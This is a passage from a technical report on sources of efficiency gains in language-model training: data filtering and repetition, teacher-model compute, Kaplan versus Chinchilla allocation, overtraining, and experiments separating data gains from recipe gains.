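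A more widely quoted figure from the same work is a 6.6-fold saving in compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 64 percent on MMLU, close to the 66 percent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The saving reflects differences in model recipe and compute allocation as well as data. Llama 3 8B, the small Llama model mentioned earlier, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal. Developers do this to get a small model that takes less compute to run, but it raises the training compute needed for a given score. By a rough estimate from the corrected scaling law, compute-optimal models with the same predicted losses as these two would differ in compute by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 6.6.

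*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* avoids this problem by comparing corpora at compute-optimal allocations. For each corpus, the researchers trained 53 models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then fitted two curves for each test, one predicting the loss on the test's own text from N and D, and the other predicting accuracy from that loss. Together, the curves give the compute needed to reach a given accuracy with each corpus when N and D are optimally balanced.

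The study's own filter, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects web pages that resemble test questions. A program compares 10 million web documents with the practice questions that come with ten standard tests and marks the documents closest to any question. A fastText classifier learns to recognise such documents and then scores the full pool. Keeping the top 10 percent of tokens gave these data gains:

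| BETR compared with | RefinedWeb pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier filter | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| The DCLM-Baseline filter | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-CC's own quality filter | not applicable | 2.8 |

Dividing the first row by the second implies that the DCLM-Baseline filter alone produced a gain of about 2.6 times on the RefinedWeb pool and 1.9 times on Nemotron-CC. If software progress is 3 times a year, a gain of 2.6 times equals about ten months of progress, and a gain of 4.7 times equals about seventeen months.

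In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) focused on choosing examples for the classifier. They tested each candidate set of good text by adding it to the last 10 billion tokens of training for a nearly finished billion-parameter model and checking whether the model's scores improved. This took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 to train a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the classifier on the best examples and used it to filter FineWeb, a public web corpus.

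Models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained with the same recipe on about 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.3 percent on nine English tests when trained on FineWeb, 44.6 percent on FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 percent on Ultra-FineWeb. A second round of training the classifier that selected Ultra-FineWeb's data improved results, but a third did not. Converting Ultra-FineWeb's 3.6-point improvement over FineWeb into a data gain would require scores for models trained on FineWeb with more compute.

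### Counting better tokens as more tokens

If each token of a better corpus counts as q tokens of the old one, the data term becomes B/(qD)^β. To reach the same loss on the old corpus, a model with the same N parameters needs qD tokens, and therefore q times as much compute. If the run on the new corpus is compute-optimal, so is the larger run on the old corpus, and no other split between parameters and tokens would reach that loss with less compute. The data gain is then exactly q at every scale.

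This works only if better text leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Suppose instead that the new corpus raises β slightly, from 0.366 to 0.38, with the same B. Loss now falls faster as tokens are added, so q depends on D, rising from about 2.4 at 10 billion tokens to about 3.2 at 10 trillion.

A corpus can also change the irreducible loss, E₀. If the old corpus contains no chemistry and the new one does, extra tokens from the old corpus will not bring a model to the same loss on chemistry questions. In the corrected scaling law, lowering E₀ by 0.03 reduces loss about as much as quadrupling compute for the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. With about 10,000 times that model's compute, scaling could remove only another 0.03 of loss. Beyond that point, no amount of compute would let a model trained on the old corpus match one trained on the new corpus, so the data gain would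 be infinite.

A single multiplier also cannot describe two corpora whose curves cross. Wang and colleagues compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu. After 8 billion training tokens, FineWeb-Edu gave the better score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. After 380 billion tokens, FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so repetition does not explain the reversal. The data gain from educational filtering on HellaSwag therefore fell from above 1 in the short run to below 1 in the long run.

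Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, met the same difficulty with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They describe a model's error after n training examples as

$$y = a n^{b} + d$$

where b is negative and d is the irreducible error. A more negative b means that the error falls faster, and they use b to represent the quality of the data. They found that counting good examples as a larger number of ordinary ones could not describe mixtures of data of different quality. They also had to let b change as the model saw the same examples again.

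### Choosing text that resembles the test

As with the cleaned scientific text, the measured gain from better data depends on which tests the researchers choose. For BETR on Nemotron-CC, the gain over no filtering was 10.4 on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 5.2 on MMLU, and 1.8 on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The researchers suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, and less with general language skill, which can be learned from all kinds of text.

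Ultra-FineWeb's gains are also concentrated in science questions. Its scores on the two ARC science tests are more than 10 points above FineWeb's, and these tests account for two-thirds of the improvement in the nine-test average. Scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande barely change. An average with fewer science questions would make the same corpus look less valuable.

Selecting text for particular tests can make the gain look larger than it is for other uses. The researchers behind BETR checked this by scoring their 7-billion-parameter models on 39 tests that had played no part in the selection:

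| Corpus (RefinedWeb pool) | The ten targeted tests | The 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Choosing training data to target the ten tests raised scores on them by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered scores on the other tests by 2.1 points. The data gain is therefore 1.8 when measured on the ten tests and below 1 when measured on the others. The ten tests cover science, general knowledge, common sense and reading, so even a fairly broad set of tests can give a misleading result.

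The models do better on the targeted tests because more of their training text covers the subjects and formats of those tests, not because test questions leaked into it. Selecting text with the practice questions gave an average score of 62.3, compared with 62.4 when the actual test questions were used. Removing copied test questions from the corpus also made little difference. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag from their corpus, scores rose slightly.

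Most filters have some target of this kind, even when their developers do not state one. Researchers try one set of good examples, check the test scores, and then try another. This process has not produced a universal standard of quality. The top-ranked tenths of documents for DCLM-Baseline and the two BETR corpora in the table overlap by only 19 percent.

### Why a stricter filter stops paying

A filter that keeps the best tenth of a pool of text raises the average quality but leaves only a tenth as many tokens. The smaller pool is not a problem while the training run needs fewer tokens than the filter leaves. Beyond that point, the developer has to repeat the filtered text or add lower-quality text.

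Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text in more than 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters. If U is the number of unique tokens and k is the number of passes after the first, they estimate that the training is worth

$$D' = U\left[1 + k^{*}\left(1 - e^{-k/k^{*}}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens, with k* about 15. Early repetitions are almost as good as new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7U, and an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Later repetitions are worth less and less. Even unlimited passes are never worth more than 16U.

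The formula shows how good a filter has to be. The top 10 percent of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, while leading developers train on 15 trillion or more. For a run of 15 trillion tokens on this pool, the formula gives:

| Share of the pool kept | Unique tokens | Passes | Worth in fresh tokens | Quality needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 | 14.6 trillion | 1 |
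| 30% | 1.9 trillion | 7.9 | 12.4 trillion | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.63 trillion | 24 | 8.0 trillion | 1.8 |
| 3% | 0.19 trillion | 79 | 3.0 trillion | 4.9 |

The last column is the value of q at which the filtered text is as useful as the whole pool. For this run, the top 3 percent would have to be almost five times as valuable per token as the average. In a run of 100 billion tokens, none of these filters would require repeating text, so even the strictest would be more useful than the whole pool at any q above 1.

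Goyal and colleagues observed such a reversal. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept the 10% whose images and captions matched best. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher, on average over 18 tasks, than the model trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million examples, when the first model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the model trained on the whole pool scored higher. The crossing point may be different for language models, which learn differently and rarely repeat their data so many times.

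In language models the best filter becomes looser with scale even when no text is repeated. With BETR on Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3 percent was best at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10 percent was best around 10²² and 30 percent was best at 10²³. The last of these budgets is an extrapolation, since the fitted models used less than 10²² FLOP. The researchers summarise the trend as

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

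where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep. Small models seem to need carefully chosen text, while larger ones can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. Repetition adds a second reason to loosen the filter.

Later work suggests that heavy repetition can make a model worse, whereas in the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated tokens can lose all their value but cannot do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over their data and compared them with models trained for only one. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the model that repeated its data ended with a higher loss than the one-pass model.

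They found that the extra loss from using repeated text in place of fresh text depends on a single ratio:

$$z = \frac{kN}{U}, \qquad \Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}$$

Here ΔL is in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens. ΔL is almost proportional to model size. With the same number of passes over the same corpus, it is about twelve times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters. In separate runs on a fixed corpus, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses the same ratio in its penalty for repetition and, according to Chai and Xiong, favours fewer passes at large compute budgets.

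The two formulas give different estimates of the harm from many passes over the same data, but under both, a filter that suits a small training run can be too strict for a large one. An experiment with small models can therefore overstate how much compute the same filter would save in a large model. Data work as a whole may still matter as much at scale, because a developer can loosen the filter, collect more text or generate new text with a model.

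### The teacher's compute

Some of the gains from better data come partly from compute that nobody recorded. The clearest case is distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher model. The student learns more from each token because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, while ordinary text shows only the word that came next.

DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's 2018 model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent as much compute. If we ignore the small loss of capability, this looks like a compute-equivalent gain of about 33.

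The figure leaves out the compute that went into BERT. If training BERT took 100 units and training DistilBERT took 3, then producing DistilBERT from scratch took at least 103, and there was no saving. The saving becomes real when several students share one teacher. With n students, each of which would otherwise have needed the full 100 units, the gain is

$$\frac{100}{3 + 100/n}$$

This is just under 1 for one student, 7.7 for ten and 25 for a hundred. It approaches 33 only if there are very many students, or if the teacher already exists for other reasons and its compute does not count.

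The teacher also uses compute when it produces training material. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, generating each token takes 140 billion operations (2N, where N is the model's parameter count), and training the student on it takes 42 billion (6N). If only the student's training compute is recorded, the figure covers less than a quarter of the total, even when the total excludes the teacher's own training. Reusing the text for more passes or more students reduces the generation compute per training token.

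Synthetic rewriting raises the same issue on a larger scale. If a model with 10 billion parameters (a size assumed for illustration) wrote the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC, generation alone would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, compared with about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Filtering usually adds much less compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language model takes 6,000 GPU hours, about as much as five of their small training runs but very little compared with a leading developer's main run. Their fastText classifier needs no GPUs and finishes in about 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors. However, the good examples used to train it include documents that a language model had rated highly and educational text that a language model had written. Even a filter that takes very little compute to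 run can therefore depend on the compute that went into an earlier model.

Unrecorded compute biases the estimated yearly rate of software progress only if its share of total compute changes. If developers always left out the same fraction of their compute, every figure would be too low by the same factor and the trend would be unaffected. But if newer models rely more on teacher models than older ones did, recorded compute falls relative to actual compute, and the difference looks like software progress.

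## What changes when compute is reallocated between parameters and tokens

An allocation gain needs no change to the corpus or the model recipe. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count (N) and training token count (D) can use the scaling law to calculate how much compute a better split would have saved.

### The best split for a fixed budget

If C is fixed, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

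$$L = E_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger model has a smaller parameter term, but it leaves fewer tokens in the budget, which makes the data term larger. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this condition with C = 6ND produces the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the compute-optimal N and D:

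$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, so the two should grow at almost the same rate. For GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

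To convert a poor split into compute, suppose that a model is k times as large as the optimum for its budget and therefore trains on 1/k of the optimal number of tokens. Some algebra gives the factor by which its compute exceeds what an optimal run would need for the same loss:

$$W(k) = \left[\frac{\beta k^{-\alpha} + \alpha k^{\beta}}{\alpha+\beta}\right]^{\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha\beta}}$$

This excess factor depends on k but not on the size of the budget. It is 1.2 for a model twice the optimal size, 1.9 at four times and 5.6 at ten times. For a model a tenth of the optimal size, it is 5.4. Correcting the allocation therefore saves much compute only when the model is far from the optimal size.

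### Kaplan's law and the Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal number of parameters N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the optimal number of tokens D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this law would make the model more than five times larger and use slightly less than twice as many tokens. They reasoned that large models learn more from each token, so the best use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off.

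By 2022, many developers had built successors to GPT-3 with up to 530 billion parameters, but they still trained most of these models on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the optimal split in three ways. First, they found the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes with each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the scaling law with separate parameter and data terms. In the three estimates, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. By these estimates, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with roughly three times as many parameters on roughly three times as many tokens.

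DeepMind tested its scaling law at full scale by training Chinchilla, the model the law is usually named after. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The comparison supports the direction of the new law's prediction but does not isolate the gain from reallocation, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of sources. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a fall in loss of 0.08. The corrected scaling law predicts a fall of only about 0.03 from the change in parameters and tokens. The law describes loss on other text, so the two figures need not match, but the other changes may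 well have contributed to the larger fall. Hoffmann and colleagues also caution that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data may have included more of the test passages.

### Why the earlier law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a single schedule that lowered the rate over about 130 billion tokens, and they used losses from partway through it as the results of shorter runs. The rate was still high at those points, so training on less data looked less effective than it would have been with a schedule that matched the length of the run.

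Later experiments found that this matters little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one fault at a time. Their starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted that figure for batch size (the amount of text in each training step). Without the adjustment, Kaplan's exponent is 0.88. On the RefinedWeb corpus, the successive corrections gave:

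| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for N | Optimal tokens per parameter, over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of Kaplan) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

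The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates compute by about 10 percent for the largest models in the experiment and about 90 percent for the smallest. Because the error is much larger for small models, it distorts the relation between compute budget and best model size.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. At small budgets, this was at least as long as the optimal training run, so small models had to train on extra tokens to get past it. At larger budgets the warm-up no longer mattered and the optimal number of tokens hardly rose, so nearly all the additional compute went to model size.

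In the final row of the table, a constant learning rate yields the Chinchilla exponent, so a matching decay schedule is not essential for recovering it. Porian and colleagues recovered this exponent from runs that, like Kaplan's, stopped well before convergence. This counts against the explanation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes Kaplan's mistake to measuring models before their training had converged.

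*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law, removed the embedding parameters from N and C, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, which ended at 1.5 billion parameters. Embeddings are half the parameters in a model with about 20 million, but a negligible share in a very large one. A power law fitted to the simulated models had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the data came from a law with an exponent of about 0.5.

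Pearce and Song confirmed with five tiny models that the exponent relating optimal model size to compute depends on how parameters are counted. It was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect. Pearce and Song attribute more of the error in Kaplan's law to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do, but in both studies it is the largest single cause. Kaplan's law described small models fairly well, and the error became serious when developers extrapolated it to compute budgets thousands of times larger.

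### How much compute GPT-3 could have saved

With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues printed (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E₀ = 1.69), GPT-3 has a parameter term of 0.061 and a data term of 0.251. Its loss is therefore 0.312 above E₀, mostly because it was trained on too little data. The compute-optimal run with the same loss has 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens and takes 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, while GPT-3 used 3.0 times as much compute.

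The excess factor is sensitive to the constants. It falls from 3.0 to 2.4 with two more decimal places in the exponents (0.3392 and 0.2849). With the corrected constants, the two terms are 0.059 and 0.132, the matching optimal run has 41 billion parameters and 777 billion tokens, and the excess factor is 1.6.

The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess factor, original constants | Excess factor, corrected constants |
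|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The corrected column is more credible. The original constants give an optimum of 87 tokens per parameter for a budget of GPT-3's size, which conflicts with other results from the same study. For Gopher's budget, the first of the study's three methods gives an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. The optimum in the final row of Porian's table, 14 to 16 tokens per parameter, is also much closer to the corrected law's 19 than to 87.

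The saving could still be somewhat larger. At their highest compute budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the optimal model size was growing more slowly than a power law predicts. If so, the largest models were even more oversized than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that constants fitted to DeepMind's models and text apply to GPT-3.

### What developers did and what the formula advised

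Published estimates of the allocation gain are often higher than 1.6, partly because they use a different baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate what a developer would have lost by following Kaplan's law exactly. They take the original Chinchilla constants as the truth and use Kaplan's law only to choose N and D:

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

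They then divide C by the compute that an optimal split would need to reach the resulting loss. This gives the gain from changing laws as a function of compute:

$$M(C) = \frac{C}{5.4\times10^{19}}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{6.51}$$

Here N and D are the values that Kaplan's law gives for the budget C, and A, B, α and β are the original Chinchilla constants.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use to represent 2023, M is 3.7. At GPT-3's budget it is 11. (They also offer a simpler power law for budgets above roughly 10²³ FLOP, but at GPT-3's budget it gives only about 5, because it leaves out the parameter term.)

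The gain of 11 does not apply to GPT-3. Kaplan's law as written above would have given it 513 billion parameters and 102 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. OpenAI instead trained a model a third of that size on three times as much text, which already avoided most of the inefficiency that M measures.

Kaplan's law itself also allows another reading. Kaplan and colleagues state it in terms of the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which assumes training with very small batches. At the batch size they recommend as a compromise between speed and efficiency, a run takes twice that minimum. If GPT-3's budget is the actual compute, the law recommends a smaller model and more tokens:

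| Split of GPT-3's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Excess factor, original constants | Excess factor, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Kaplan's law, budget read as minimum compute | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
| Kaplan's law, budget read as twice the minimum | 309 billion | 170 billion | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The allocation gain at a single budget can therefore range from 1.6 to 11, depending on the baseline and constants. For historical progress, the relevant baseline is the allocation developers actually used, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

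Ho and colleagues used a different method to get their range of 2 to 4. They found the lowest loss that Kaplan's law predicts for a given budget, then the compute at which the Chinchilla law predicts the same loss. The gain rises from 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 to 4 at the scale of PaLM. This method changes the loss formula as well as the split of compute. The two laws come from models trained on different text, and Kaplan's has no irreducible loss term, so part of the calculated gain may not come from allocation. Using one loss formula for both splits, as in M(C), avoids this.

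Ho and colleagues justify their baseline by noting that GPT-3 and PaLM had 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, which they describe as close to Kaplan's recommendation. But for GPT-3, Kaplan's law gives 0.2 or 0.5 tokens per parameter, depending on how it is read. Their range still fits the excess factors of actual models reasonably well, although with the corrected constants most of these factors are at the lower end of the range or just below it.

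### A correction that works only once

The cost of following Kaplan's law grows with the budget. Its recommended N rises as C^0.73 and the optimum as about C^0.51, so the model's oversize, k, increases as C^0.22. The gain from switching to the optimal split is:

| Training compute (FLOP) | M(C), original constants | Same calculation, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.4 |
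| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.7 |

The two laws give the same optimal split at a compute budget between 5 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. From 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, following the wrong law wastes at most about a fifth of the compute that an optimal run needs. A developer testing both splits in small experiments would have struggled to tell them apart.

The growth in the table reflects a widening gap between an optimal developer and an imaginary one who keeps following Kaplan's law as budgets grow, rather than continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At around 10²³ FLOP, that growth would raise M by a factor of about 1.7 each year without any new discovery. A developer who has already adopted the optimal split has an excess factor of 1 at every budget and gains nothing more from it.

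The same problem arises with other scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the yearly growth by that measure is zero.

Better text can shift the optimal split between parameters and tokens. If each token becomes worth two old ones, the optimal model under the corrected law is 1.4 times as large and trains on 30 percent fewer tokens, so the best ratio falls from about 19 tokens per parameter to 9. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* cites experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which cleaner data also favoured larger models. However, loss changes little near the optimum, so a developer who doubled the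 quality of the text and kept the old split would use only about 5 percent more compute than necessary. Data gains and allocation gains are therefore nearly independent at this size, and small adjustments of the ratio will not add up to another gain as large as the one from correcting the oversized models.

### Training small models past the optimum

The compute-optimal split does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training, about 2N operations per token. Developers therefore train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls overtraining.

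Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, has 1,875 tokens per parameter. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The scaling law gives the compute-optimal model with the same loss:

| | Llama 3 8B | Optimal model, original constants | Optimal model, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 26 billion | 34 billion |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
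| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token when running (FLOP) | 16 billion | 52 billion | 68 billion |
| Excess factor of Llama 3 8B | | 2.0 | 5.5 |

With the corrected constants, training the small model takes an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP but saves about 52 billion operations on every token it later processes. The total saving exceeds the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. With the original constants, this takes about 10 trillion tokens, because they imply both less extra training compute and a smaller saving per token. A widely used model could process that much text, so choosing the small model can be efficient overall. An estimate based on training compute alone leaves out the saving and treats all the extra compute as lost efficiency, equivalent to a gain of only 0.5 or 0.18.

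Whether allocation improved between GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B depends on which constants are used. With the original constants, the excess factor fell from 3.0 to 2.0, an allocation gain of 1.5. It rose from 1.6 to 5.5 with the corrected constants, meaning that Llama 3 8B's split needed 3.4 times as much compute, relative to the optimum, as GPT-3's did. The corrected constants fit the experiments better, but applying them to Llama 3 8B means extrapolating from runs of at most about 500 billion tokens to one of 15 trillion, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact factor of 5.5.

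The corrected law also predicts that GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B would have almost the same loss, 2.01 and 2.02, if they had shared a recipe and corpus. Yet GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU and Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent. If the law holds at this range, the improvement came from better data and a better recipe. The training-compute comparison would then understate the improvement, because much of Llama 3 8B's training compute went toward reducing the compute needed to run it.

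Overtraining has much less effect on the largest models. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text, or 37 tokens per parameter, and its excess factor is about 1.1 with either set of constants. Estimates of software progress will therefore include a large allocation loss if they track small models, but almost none if they track the largest ones. Leading developers mostly no longer publish N and D for their best models, so outsiders cannot calculate how far those models are from the compute-optimal split.

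## Experiments that separate data gains from model gains

The regressions described earlier cannot separate the effect of a better corpus from that of a method that extracts more from each token, because both multiply D in the equation. Researchers can separate these effects by training models themselves with combinations of recipe and corpus that they choose. The data gain is the improvement from changing only the corpus, and the model gain is the improvement from changing only the recipe.

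Few people have run such experiments. In September 2026, two researchers published one that varied both the recipe and the corpus, and the data gain was three times the model gain. Gundlach and colleagues kept a single corpus and varied parts of the recipe. One architecture change accounted for most of the total gain they measured, but that total excludes gains from data.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

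For each year from 2019 to 2025, the two researchers chose one open model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. Between those two models, developers adopted better optimizers, new ways of encoding word order, cleaner initializations and better normalization (rescaling that keeps a model's internal numbers in a workable range). The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training set with about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, the classifier-filtered corpus of Wang and colleagues.

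The researchers trained combinations of these from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest budget is about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. All the models shared a tokenizer, a batch size and a context length of 2,048 tokens. For each combination and budget, they varied the model size and used the loss on unseen text from the same corpus to find the compute-optimal size. Better allocation therefore contributes little to the gains they report.

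They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. To convert scores into compute, they took the score that the 2019 version reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which a newer version reached it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Range per year (one standard deviation) |
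|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The multipliers are probably a little too high. The researchers count compute as 6ND without the embedding parameters, the convention that misled Kaplan and colleagues. This leaves out a larger share of the compute in smaller models, so it favors the newer version in each comparison, which is the smaller one.

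Two of the intermediate steps made results worse. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's, although it had done better at the four lower budgets and gave a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers suspect noise in the test scores. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English, so the result reflects the choice of OLMES as the test more than the general value of The Pile. The multipliers for both NeoX and The Pile also come from extrapolated curves, and the researchers' version of GPT-3 trained unstably on The Pile.

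They expect the true uncertainty in the model gain to exceed the range in the table, because they tuned only one setting, the peak learning rate. They searched for its best value at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to estimate it for the rest. For OLMo-2 they used the values Ai2 had published for small models.

### What small models leave out

The joint rate of 1.57 times a year is about half the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. The two researchers give several reasons. Some changes in the newer recipes, such as OLMo-2's extra normalization, help mainly in large models or with long texts. Others reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it. The models share a tokenizer, so the rate excludes gains from better tokenizers. A different choice of corpus or recipe for each year would also have changed the figures.

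They think model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much model research has gone into preventing this. The benefit can't be seen in a small model that would have trained without trouble anyway.

They also think the data gain may shrink with scale, because large models can learn from text of mixed quality and because a strict filter leaves too little text for long training runs.

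Neither effect could appear in the experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. BETR's fitted formula for the best filter would keep only about 2 percent of the text at this budget, compared with more than 20 percent at 10²³ FLOP. The experiment therefore measured the gain of 12 under conditions that strongly favour filtering.

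In another respect, the experiment may understate the contribution of data, because most of its corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive. The researchers did not test synthetic text, material written by paid experts or text from new sources.

### Dividing a joint gain

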